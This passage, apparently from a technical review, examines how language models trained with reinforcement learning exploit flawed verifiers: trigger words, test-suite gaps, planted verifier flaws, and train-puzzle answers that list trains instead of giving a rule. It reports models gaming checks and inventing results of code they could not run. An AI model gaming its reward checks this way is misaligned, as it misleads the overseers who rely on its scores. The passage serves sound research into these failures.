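On a seven-point scale, the judges without rubrics rated the trained policy's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Overall quality fell by about one point. With the weak judge it fell by more than two, so a better judge reduced the decline but did not prevent it.

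The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Criteria of this kind made up 90.2% of the total weight, while those that require checking whether a claim is true or that something unwanted is absent made up only 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell slightly from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should mention much more easily than all the ways it might mislead.

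Rubrics written by people have a milder form of the same imbalance. Physicians wrote the HealthBench rubrics, which give 76.1% of their weight to things an answer should contain and 22.5% to correctness and things to avoid. So a higher HealthBench score, like the one the strong judge produced, doesn't show whether the answers improved overall. The judges that preferred the original model are also language models, and some of their preference may reflect a bias toward shorter answers that patients or doctors would not share.

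In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a policy scored 35.9 on HealthBench when trained on rubrics that a model wrote with access to a reference answer, and 32.0 when the model wrote them without one. They also cite experiments in which incomplete rubrics lowered scores gradually, but rubrics with reversed criteria reduced a score from 23.4 to 2.9.

Developers have proposed changing the rubric during or before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a method that randomly removes some criteria at each step, which makes it harder for the policy to tailor its answers to one fixed list. But removing criteria can't supply a missing one, such as a requirement that the dose be correct. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes an attempt to repair faulty rubrics before training starts, and presents the two approaches as complementary.

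### Judging a web page by using it

Despite these faults, judges can assess qualities that tests miss. A web page can run without an error and still have unreadable text, a broken animation or a menu that covers the button below it. The Qwen team's work on such pages in *The Verification Horizon* is the strongest example of what a judge can add.

The team's first judge assesses the source code and screenshots against a checklist that averages 25.9 items per task. About 38% of the items concern whether the page works, and the rest cover content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality. People who used the checklists agreed with each other more often and were less inclined to favour pages that looked impressive but didn't work.

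On 671 tasks, this judge ranked eight models in nearly the same order as human annotators, with a rank correlation of 0.81 or 0.91 depending on the judge model. But in individual comparisons between two models, it agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. Ties probably account for much of the disagreement, since a judge that usually preferred the worse page could not rank the models so well. Still, GRPO compares individual outputs, so a correct ranking of models is weak evidence that the reward is right.

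When the team used such judges in reinforcement learning, the policy learned to raise its score by writing more and more styling code and JavaScript. Screenshots also show only one state of the page, so they may not include a menu that opens after a click or a form that rejects a wrong entry.

The second judge therefore uses the page in a browser. A model receives the task, the checklist and a description of the page's elements, and writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button, filling in a form or scrolling. A program carries out the actions and records what happens. The judge model then scores frames from the recording, together with the source code, against the checklist. Planning all the actions at once costs less than letting an agent decide after every click, and avoids the errors that build up over many decisions.

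With this judge, the policy's outputs stayed stable in length during reinforcement learning, and the policy scored higher on tests than with either of the judges that relied on code and screenshots. In a separate experiment, the team generated four pages per task, used the browser judge to choose among them, and trained an intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus on the chosen pages. The model's score in the team's human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. This is better evidence of real improvement than a score from another judge model, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from using the browser, because the published result doesn't include a comparison with pages chosen by the older judges.

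The Qwen team demonstrated resistance to one kind of gaming, padding code. Extra code that changes nothing on the screen earns little reward from a judge that scores a recording of the page in use. A policy could still learn to make a page look right for the actions the planner usually chooses. If a "Save" button displays a confirmation but stores nothing, the recording will look correct unless the planned actions include reloading the page.

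## Random, systematic and exploitable errors

A verifier that wrongly accepts one output in ten may slow training slightly, or it may ruin the policy. The result depends partly on whether wrong outputs pass by chance or because of something the policy can repeat.

### Expected reward when errors are random

Suppose a verifier accepts each correct output with probability R and each wrong one with probability F, whatever else the output contains. Let c be 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Its expected reward is

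$$E[r] = F + Jc, \qquad J = R - F = 1 - F - (1 - R)$$

J, or Youden's index, is 1 minus the sum of the verifier's two error rates. If the verifier accepts 20% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of correct ones, J is 0.7. A wrong output earns an average reward of 0.2, and a correct one earns 0.9. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels the 0.2 that both kinds of output earn on average. The policy learns from the remaining gap of 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier.

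As J falls toward zero, correct outputs have less of an advantage and learning slows. At J = 0, for instance when the verifier accepts half of all outputs regardless of quality, correct outputs receive no more reward than wrong ones and the updates cancel out on average. When J is below zero, wrong outputs receive more reward, so training makes the policy worse.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the resulting difference between the expected advantages of correct and wrong outputs. If the policy is right with probability p, then

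$$\text{gap} = \frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}, \qquad q = F + Jp$$

where q is the average reward. They estimate that training at J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier. By the same formula, the cost can be much higher on hard tasks:

| Verifier | Gap if the policy is right 50% of the time | Gap if it is right 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2.00 | 7.14 |
| J = 0.7, rejects 30% of correct outputs | 1.47 | 5.96 |
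| J = 0.7, accepts 20% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of correct ones | 1.41 | 1.71 |

A rare correct output normally stands out in its group, but not if a fifth of the wrong outputs also earn a reward. The gap between it and the wrong outputs then shrinks to about a quarter of its size. False negatives do much less damage at the same J when correct outputs are rare.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping the test verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. The table shows averages over five runs of 1,410 steps.

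| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The model improved when J was positive, hardly changed at zero and lost nearly all its ability just below zero. The two runs at J = 0.3 also fit the formula. At the model's starting accuracy, the gap is more than twice as large when all the errors are false negatives.

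Rad and colleagues argue that random errors affect how fast a policy learns but not the level it finally reaches. Their noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have caught up. The argument also assumes that training has no penalty for moving away from the original model. Many trainers use such a penalty, and Rad and colleagues' analysis predicts that the policy then settles at a level that depends on J. Gupta and Joshi use this to help explain why random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points in the experiments of El Mansouri and colleagues, who trained with a penalty and for a fixed time.

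### The case that an imperfect verifier is good enough

The most direct evidence for tolerance comes from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 MBPP problems with three tests each. Each time a problem came up, there was a fixed probability that they would reverse every test result for all 16 outputs in the group. They then evaluated the policy on 90 other problems, using the correct results.

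The clean run scored 0.890, averaged over two late checks. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within one percentage point of that, and at 30% it was two points lower. The experiment is too small to confirm such a narrow margin, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The best scores fell by about 8 points at 40% and 30 points at 50%.

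Reversing a group changes the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens to one group in five, four groups move the policy in the right direction and one moves it equally far in the wrong direction. The net update is about 60% of its original size, which matches a J of 0.6.

Errors in individual outputs did more harm than errors in whole groups. Reversing all the results of one output in ten, or one test result in ten, lowered the best scores of two models by 3.0 to 4.6 points. Reversing whole groups at the same rate lowered them by less than one point. Individual reversals can change which outputs look better than others in the same group. However, most of these settings had only one or two runs.

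Gupta and Joshi report a similar result from Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards for whole questions. With rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, close to the 75.85% it reached without flips. At 50%, the model didn't learn, as the theory predicts.

The tolerance failed in other settings. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, collapsed with 30% of the questions flipped, although J was still 0.4. In another run, Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge that predicted whether each test would pass. The policy's true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's reward continued to rise. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct outputs, but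 the smaller one had lower precision. Because each judge was used in only one run, this is weak evidence that errors that depend on an output's content behave differently from random flips.

A model's score can rise even when the reward is uninformative. Shao and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one suggestion is that the model had seen the benchmark during its earlier training. Much of the evidence that training tolerates noisy rewards comes from Qwen models, so some of that tolerance may have little to do with the verifier.

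### When the same wrong program passes every time

The random-flip experiments resample the errors during training, but a gap in a test suite stays the same. Zhang points out that a weak suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so the error doesn't average out. Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots in a verifier.

For example, a policy might be asked to write a program that returns the largest number in a list, with no test that uses a list of only negative numbers. It writes eight programs. One is correct and passes, two incorrectly start their maximum at 0 but also pass, and the other five fail. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so all three passing programs get an advantage of about +1.29 and the rest get about −0.77.

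Now suppose the verifier still passes two of the seven wrong programs, but a random two each time. The table shows the average advantage each of the same eight programs would receive over many such groups.

| Program | A fixed gap in the tests | Two wrong programs pass at random |
|---|---|---|
| The correct program | +1.29 | +1.29 |
| Each of the two that start at 0 | +1.29 | −0.18 |
| Each of the other five | −0.77 | −0.18 |

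Training gradually makes every wrong program less likely when the errors are random. But if there is a fixed gap in the tests, training reinforces the two flawed programs as strongly as the correct one, and the flawed programs together receive two thirds of the positive advantage.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes a simple reference case in which a policy is trained to the optimum with a penalty for moving away from the original model. In theory, such a policy keeps the original proportions among outputs that earn the same reward. If the penalty is very small, the policy in the example would end up writing the correct program a third of the time, up from 12.5%, and a flawed one two thirds of the time, while its reward reached 100%. After that, every output in a group earns the same reward, so training has no reward differences left to learn from.

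Ordinary gradient training can be less favourable because, when two outputs earn the same reward for a prompt, the probability of the more common one tends to grow faster. If both flawed programs are the same program, that program starts out twice as common as the correct one and may displace it.

### A low error rate that rises during training

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) defines an error as random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and as systematic if its probability depends on the task or on some other property of the output, such as a word or a format. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A systematic error can therefore persist without being exploitable, for example if the policy never produces its trigger.

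The policy can change the rate of a systematic error by changing its outputs. Suppose a verifier is perfect except that it accepts anything containing a certain phrase, and 1% of the policy's wrong outputs contain it. Then F is 1% and J is 0.99, which looks almost ideal. If the policy learns to include the phrase in every output, F rises to 100% and J falls to zero, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

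To see how such errors affect training, Egashira and colleagues used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can check exactly. They added one known error at a time to this exact verifier and trained two models for 500 steps, with four outputs per problem. The table shows first-attempt accuracy on 500 new problems.

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
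|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output with the word "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output with the word "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

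Before training, the two models answered correctly 20.6% and 16.2% of the time at the sampling setting used in training. Training with a verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random still produced large gains, but training with one that accepted a single word reduced both models' accuracy almost to zero. These patterns held across three random seeds and in a shorter experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model.

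Rewarding "Certainly" and rewarding "python" had different effects because the two words came with different behaviour. Rewarding "Certainly" taught the models to begin with that word and then do the calculation, mostly correctly. Accuracy levelled off once nearly every output earned full reward. Rewarding "python" taught the models to write code they couldn't run and then make up its result.

A verifier with fewer errors could even produce worse policies. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct value, instead of both, halved the range of accepted wrong answers. Yet the policies ended up worse, especially OLMo, probably because they learned to estimate consistently too high or too low.

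Systematic false negatives were much less harmful, since a policy can learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to reply in Chinese, while OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that the language detector did not classify as English. Both then learned arithmetic, though more slowly. A policy can avoid false negatives this way only if some correct answer can pass. If the verifier rejects every answer to a task, the policy learns nothing from that task.

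### How common the trigger is and what comes with it

To find out which triggers do the most harm, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo about 60 times, each time rewarding a different three-word phrase. The original model used each phrase in 5% to 15% of its outputs. For each phrase they calculated a conditional advantage:

$$C = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} A_i^*$$

S is the set of outputs that contain the phrase, and A* is the advantage each output would get from a perfect verifier. C is positive if outputs with the phrase are correct more often than others for the same problem. C doesn't measure how much reward the phrase gets, because every phrase in this experiment got full reward.

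| Phrase | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

Rewarding "reason step by" taught the model to repeat the prompt without ever answering. "To the result" appears in ordinary calculations ("add 5 to the result"), so when it was rewarded, the model kept solving problems but stopped improving. "Let me verify" was associated with wrong answers slightly more strongly than "reason step by", but it was half as common, and the model learned to give correct answers without using it.

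This last result shows that full reward doesn't guarantee exploitation. Correct answers also earned full reward and were probably more common than "let me verify" at the start, so their share could grow faster. But the experiment had only one run per phrase, and 5.9% is not a general threshold.

Some triggers are harder to reach. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so the faulty verifier trained it as well as the clean one did. The researchers also tried accepting any output within a certain length range. Most of these errors only delayed learning, because it is hard for a policy to hit an exact length. The policy exploited them more when the range was near 300 tokens, the length it tended toward anyway.

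Using the exact verifier for one step in ten was enough to make the plateaus temporary, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

### Why a trigger that paid half the time went unused

In a further experiment, the verifier accepted outputs containing "python" only some of the time. With an 80% chance of acceptance, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. With a 50% chance, the models didn't exploit the word at all and learned almost as well as with the clean verifier.

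Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low. But that advantage depends only on whether the answers are truly correct, so rewarding the trigger less often doesn't change it. Egashira and colleagues give no explanation, but the average rewards suggest one.

An output that uses the trigger "python" instead of doing the arithmetic is nearly always wrong, so if the grader accepts such outputs half the time, their average reward is about 0.5. GRPO reinforces them, on average, only while the group's average reward is below that. The models start out right about a fifth of the time and can learn to be right more than 85% of the time. Once ordinary arithmetic succeeds in more than half the attempts, the trigger receives less than the average reward and training suppresses it. If the grader always accepts the trigger, doing the arithmetic can never receive a higher reward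 than using it.

The results at 80% fit this account. Qwen would need to be right more than 80% of the time for honest arithmetic to earn a higher reward. That threshold is close to the 85.6% accuracy it reached with a perfect verifier. Qwen first moved toward collapse, began to recover after about 100 steps and ended at a lower accuracy.

An unreliable flaw can still be exploitable when the policy rarely earns reward any other way. Early in training, even the trigger that works half the time earns more reward than honest arithmetic. To avoid learning to rely on the trigger, the policy must get better at the task before the trigger becomes common, which is much less likely on hard tasks. If honest attempts succeed 2% of the time, a trigger that works half the time earns 25 times as much reward.

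### A wrong answer accepted on many tasks

A shortcut that works on many tasks also gets more reinforcement than one that works on a single task. Li and colleagues studied this effect with a very small model that multiplied single digits. The task had 64 problems and 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the model's exact probability for every answer.

In one experiment, a verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each of 64 problems. Two settings had the same number of errors, but the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem in the first and the same for all of them in the second. Before training, about 12.8% of the probability the model gave to accepted answers was on wrong ones. Training lowered this share to 2.5% in the first setting and raised it to 16.0% in the second. True accuracy after training was 97.4% in the first setting and 84.0% in the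 second.

The effect arises because the model uses the same weights for every problem. When the verifier accepts an answer to one problem, training makes that answer somewhat more likely on others too, and when the verifier rejects it, training makes it less likely. Most updates therefore discourage an answer that passes on only one problem, but none discourage an answer that passes on all of them. The effect disappeared when the researchers gave each problem its own parameters.

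The size of the effect varied. When the same wrong answer was accepted on every problem, its final share ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs. At higher learning rates, even wrong answers accepted on a single problem became more common. At every learning rate where training was stable, a wrong answer accepted on many problems still became more common than one accepted on few. Results from such a small model can't show how strong the effect is in a large one, but they suggest which flaws to look for. Two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart.

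### Which generated errors a policy can exploit

An error is most exploitable when the policy already produces the behavior that triggers it, and when that behavior earns reward on many tasks and more reliably than honest work does. The harm is greatest if the policy triggers the error instead of doing the work. A missing edge case, a wrong expected answer and a judge that wrongly rewards a certain phrase meet these conditions to different degrees.

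If a test suite omits an edge case, a program that fails only on that case is rewarded every time. For example, a policy might sometimes find the maximum of a list by starting from 0, which fails when every number is negative. Training on a task that doesn't test such lists will preserve that habit, but training on tasks whose tests catch the mistake will discourage it. This may be why Zhang, who trained small models on naturally weak suites, saw no growth in rewarded wrong programs over 400 steps. The risk is higher if one generator omits the same kind of case from every suite. If no suite includes an empty list, a policy can stop handling empty lists on every task without losing any reward.

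The effect of a wrong expected answer depends on whether the policy makes the same mistake. If none of the policy's programs print the wrong answer, every attempt fails and the policy learns nothing from the task. But in the fictional-calendar problem, the verifier rejects every correct program and accepts those that use the real leap-year rule. If all the wrong programs use that rule, J is −1 on this task, so training pushes the policy toward the misreading from the start.

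An average over many tasks can hide faulty answer keys. If 85% of the tasks have perfect verifiers and 15% have faulty answer keys that give a J of −1, the average J is 0.7, the same as for the random errors at the beginning of this section. Random errors at that level slow learning on all tasks, whereas the faulty keys train the policy in the wrong direction on 15% of them, and longer training reinforces the mistake.

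Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Zhu and Kang replaced answers in an answer key with a model's own wrong answers. With 10% of the answers replaced, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points, and with all of them replaced it fell by 9.8. A method that corrects training for random errors didn't help, even when the researchers gave it the true error rates.

A judge fooled by a common opening phrase is the most exploitable of the three because it can meet all the conditions. If the judge accepts a complete answer because it contains the phrase, the policy can add the phrase and keep solving problems, as the models did with "Certainly". If the judge accepts the phrase alone, the policy can write only that and lose the ability that training was meant to improve.

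## What happens to models trained on flawed verifiers

Researchers can control a verifier's errors with random flips and planted trigger words, but the gaps in ordinary test suites are unintentional. After auditing repository tasks for such gaps, Rajan noted that nobody had yet compared training on tasks with faulty tests to training on the same tasks with repaired tests, using equal compute. In July 2026, Zhang published a similar experiment on short Python exercises.

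### One model, two test suites

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO on 250 MBPP problems. Half the runs rewarded programs that passed the original tests, about three per problem, and the other half rewarded programs that passed the extra tests from EvalPlus, about a hundred per problem. Both groups used the same problems, settings and five random seeds, and each run lasted 400 training steps. Zhang preregistered the main analysis so that it couldn't be chosen to suit the results.

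The generated suite was stronger in this comparison. The experiment measures the harm done by a few human-written tests, so its results are not evidence against generated tests.

The policies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than those trained on the generated tests, but they were no better at programming. On 292 problems that no policy had trained on, the policies trained on the generated tests solved 0.20 percentage points more (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74). These problems were also scored with EvalPlus tests, which should have favoured the policies trained on tests of that kind.

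In the audit, only 47.57% of the programs that earned reward but failed the extra tests had real bugs. The 95% interval is wide, from 36% to 61%, because the programs cluster on certain problems. When Zhang repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B, the shares were 45% and 63%, though the audit of the Llama programs was less thorough.

The gap of 0.20 points is small, but so were the policies' gains, which were 2.3 to 2.9 points on the MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 on the HumanEval problems, or about two points overall. The upper end of the interval, 0.74 points, is more than a third of that overall gain. So the experiment rules out a large loss in absolute terms, but the weak tests could still have reduced the policies' improvement by a third.

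Zhang also looked at just the 47 unseen MBPP problems whose original tests were known to accept wrong programs. On these, the Qwen policies trained on the original tests were 1.60 points behind, but the DeepSeek-Coder policies trained on them were 1.39 points ahead, so it is unclear whether training on weak tests does more damage on problems of this kind.

### Old mistakes or new exploits

A policy could earn undeserved reward by learning to exploit the tests, or by continuing to make mistakes that the tests happen to miss. If it were learning to exploit them, the share of rewarded programs that are wrong should grow. In Zhang's Qwen runs, 14.5% of the programs rewarded in the first quarter of training failed the extra tests, compared with 15.2% in the last quarter, a difference small enough to be chance. In the DeepSeek-Coder runs, the share fell slightly.

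The untrained models made the same mistakes. Zhang picked 11 problems on which the original tests repeatedly accepted a characteristic wrong output, sampled new programs from the three untrained models, and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On 9 of the 11 problems, the characteristic output was at least as common among these programs as after training. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 programs with confirmed bugs were different, so the policy was not repeating a single program that passed the original tests. A search for signs of deliberate cheating found none.

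GRPO does little to train such mistakes away, because wrong programs that pass the original tests earn the same advantage as correct ones. On some problems, every program from the untrained model that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. During training, only 14.9% of the groups with mixed rewards on these problems contained a program that passed both. In the rest, every rewarded program was wrong, and GRPO favored these programs over those that failed the original tests. Wrong programs already made up about 95% of the rewarded programs in the mixed-reward groups on these problems, which may be one reason their overall share could not grow much.

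To see whether 400 steps were too few, Zhang trained the DeepSeek-Coder and Llama models again for 800 steps, with three seeds for each suite. The share of groups in which only wrong programs earned reward did not clearly rise in any of the 12 runs. This is good evidence that the share did not rise for DeepSeek-Coder, but for Llama the test would have missed a rise of about four percentage points more often than not.

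All three models have between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, the programs are short, and the longer runs reused the same 250 problems. Within those limits, training with weak tests mostly failed to correct bugs that the models already had. That is still a problem, since the training is partly meant to correct such bugs.

### Training runs in which better tests helped

He et al. compared two sets of tests for contest problems, both of which include inputs written by language models. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with HardTests. They then evaluated the best version from the first 100 steps of each run on 105 new problems.

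| Policy | Solved on the first attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 38.48% | 56.19% |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 36.95% | 57.14% |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.42% | 64.76% |

The difference within ten attempts is eight problems. On the first attempt it is between two and three, too few to rule out chance with only one run per suite. A second experiment in the same work suggests how noisy the scores are. He and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on its own programs, using only passing ones, only failing ones or a random mixture. The mixture should have scored between the other two, but it had the lowest first-attempt score, at 32.75%, compared with 36.00% for the passing programs and 34.00% for the failing ones.

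He and colleagues found that TACO's tests rejected far more correct programs than HardTests did, as well as accepting more wrong ones. A policy trained on TACO's tests therefore misses reward for some correct programs, so false positives may not be the main reason for the advantage of HardTests.

The same uncertainty affects the training experiment in *CodeContests+*, which trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same problems with the old and the new tests, then averaged the scores of 15 answers to each LiveCodeBench problem. The new tests raised the score from 95.8% to 96.5% on easy problems, from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium ones and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones. But many of the old test suites rejected nearly every correct submission, which makes a problem useless for training whatever the model writes. Repairing those suites could produce gains this small without any change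 in false positives.

*Arctic-SWE* (2026) separates the two kinds of error better and uses much longer tasks. Its developers repaired overly lenient test suites for software tasks, then trained one policy with the original suites and another with the stricter ones on 4,889 of the tasks. The policy trained with the stricter tests was ahead at every step compared. It scored 59.1 after 200 steps, while the other never exceeded 55.5 in 350 steps. During training, however, the policy with the lenient tests appeared to master more of its tasks. Zhang saw the same inflated reward on short exercises, but in *Arctic-SWE* it came with a clear loss of ability.

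Stricter tests can help because they stop rewarding wrong repairs. They also make the policy sometimes fail certain tasks it used to always pass, which gives GRPO differences in reward between attempts to learn from.

A model can also learn from a test suite that still accepts many wrong solutions. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) compares reinforcement learning on SWE-Gym, a set of software tasks, with training on a cleaned version. Models trained on the cleaned set scored at least 1.6 points higher on average, even with any single run left out, although individual runs overlapped on each benchmark. Yet when the researchers examined 300 patches that had passed the tests during training on the cleaned set, they found that 87 were wrong and 97 were correct, and could not determine whether the other 116 were correct. Between 29% and 68% of these rewarded patches were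 therefore false positives.

Tests that rejected correct work also distorted training on the original SWE-Gym tasks. About a fifth of the groups of attempts that affected the policy because their rewards differed came from tasks with this fault. When the researchers disabled the faulty checks and reran the tests on attempts at these tasks that had received no reward, about a fifth passed.

### A logic puzzle that a list can solve

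The flaws in all these suites are natural, and researchers reported no run in which the policy found a trick and used it more and more. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a natural flaw that did lead to this behavior.

Their puzzles describe trains, the cars each one pulls, and whether it goes east or west. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Many rules can be correct, so a common way to check one is to test whether it gives the right directions for the trains in the puzzle. But a model can pass this check without finding a rule, by listing the trains that go east.

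Helff and colleagues expose such lists by renaming the trains and cars and then reapplying the model's original answer. When "train0" becomes "t1", a list that contains "train0" fails, but a rule about red cars still works.

Two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained for about 500 steps each, one rewarded by the ordinary check and the other by the check with renamed puzzles. For the first 250 steps, the copy trained on the ordinary check scored about the same on both. Then its reward kept climbing while its score on the renamed puzzles levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points on a ten-point scale. The other copy showed almost no gap at any stage, so the flaw in the ordinary check caused the gap in the first copy.

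Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 puzzles to models already in use. By their count, GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, submitted an answer that passed only the ordinary check on 368 puzzles, and the full GPT-5 did so on 4. When they raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5 mini from low to medium and then to high, the count rose from 0 to 32 and then to more than 80. Most of these answers came on the harder puzzles. Some were plain lists, but GPT-5 also wrote one that looked like a rule but named individual cars.

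The models in the comparison that were trained without verifiable rewards never took shortcuts. The comparison is weaker evidence than the training experiment, because Helff and colleagues had to guess how OpenAI trained its models. The released 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took no shortcuts either, even though it was trained with verifiable rewards, but the copy trained on these puzzles with the flawed check learned to take them.

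### Planted exploits that were slow to spread

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes an attempt to produce reward hacking on purpose. The group collected about 750 programming problems and built verifiers with 26 kinds of planted flaw. The verifier that is easiest to exploit accepts any program containing a certain comment. One of the harder ones lets the submitted program alter the inputs before the verifier uses them to compute the expected outputs. The problem descriptions contain hints disguised as log entries or specifications. A secure verifier is used to check which programs really work.

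The team trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and tried many versions of the training. Unless the prompt told the models to look for exploits, they learned to use them very slowly or not at all. In one run, the gap between the flawed and the secure verifier grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Part of that gap was unrelated to the planted flaws, because some verifiers had too few tests and passed honest programs with bugs, as in Zhang's experiment.

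The team then fine-tuned models directly on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13 kinds. When told to look for exploits, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of the exploits. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Two models with similar ability to find exploits can therefore differ widely in how often they use them.

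A smaller Qwen 3 model collapsed when Egashira and colleagues rewarded the word "python", so Qwen 3 models don't resist every shortcut. That shortcut worked on every problem, whereas EleutherAI's models faced 26 kinds of flaw that took different tricks to exploit.

### When other tasks discourage a mistake

The multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues showed that a wrong answer spreads more easily when the verifier accepts it on many problems. A simplified version of their analysis shows on how many problems the verifier must accept the answer before training makes it more common.

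Suppose a policy makes the same mistake equally often on every task, and a share u of the test suites misses it. Let V be the policy's average reward. An output with the mistake has an advantage of 1 − V where the suite accepts it and −V where the suite rejects it, leaving out the division by the standard deviation. If training on each task affects all the others equally, the total push on the mistake is

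$$u(1 - V) - (1 - u)V = u - V$$

Training makes a mistake more common as long as the share of test suites that miss it is larger than the policy's average reward. Suppose 40 of 100 suites have no test with an empty list. While the policy earns reward 30% of the time, the difference is +0.10, so training makes ignoring empty lists more common. Once the policy earns reward 60% of the time, the difference is −0.20 and training makes the mistake less common. A policy can therefore pick up a mistake early in training and lose it later. If 95 of the 100 suites have the gap, training reduces the mistake only when the policy earns reward more than 95% of the time.

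In a real model, a task counts more if the policy often makes the mistake there and if training on it strongly affects the other tasks. Li and colleagues include both factors as weights. As they point out, the formula covers only one of several effects of similar size, so it gives a likely direction rather than a forecast.

The results with GRPO fit the general pattern. When the verifier accepted a wrong answer on a single problem, the share of wrong answers among accepted ones fell by about 10 percentage points during training. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share rose by 66 points. The share rose instead of falling once the verifier accepted the same wrong answer on about 27% of the problems. In another comparison, the number of problems sharing an error explained 43% of the variation in the outcome, while the verifier's overall false positive rate explained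 only 12%.

A penalty for moving away from the original model preserves the original mix of accepted answers, but for the same reason it prevents training from suppressing a mistake that the verifier accepts on few problems. In that case, accuracy was 82.1% with a strong penalty and 97.8% without one.

### What could explain the different results

| Experiment | Tasks | Flaw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
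| Zhang | Short Python exercises | Natural, with different gaps in different suites | No growth in rewarded errors, little or no loss of ability |
| He and colleagues | Contest problems | Natural, both kinds of error | Better tests led to a better policy, one run each |
| *CodeContests+* | Contest problems | Natural, with many correct programs rejected | Small gains from better tests |
| *Arctic-SWE* | Software tasks | Natural, tests too lenient | Stricter tests led to a clearly better policy |
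| *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* | Software tasks | Natural, both kinds of error | Small gain from cleaning |
| Helff and colleagues | Logic puzzles | Natural, one trick passes every puzzle | Exploitation grew after about 250 steps |
| EleutherAI | Programming problems | Planted, 26 kinds | Exploitation grew slowly or not at all |
| Li and colleagues | Multiplication | Planted, on one problem or up to all 64 | Usually shrank on few problems and grew on many |

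Model size explains little of this. The model Li and colleagues used has about 100,000 parameters, yet it learned to give a wrong answer that passed on every problem. Among OpenAI's models, the smallest took the most shortcuts on the train puzzles. Larger models find more gaps when asked to, as the audits of command-line tasks showed, so size may matter more for flaws that are hard to discover.

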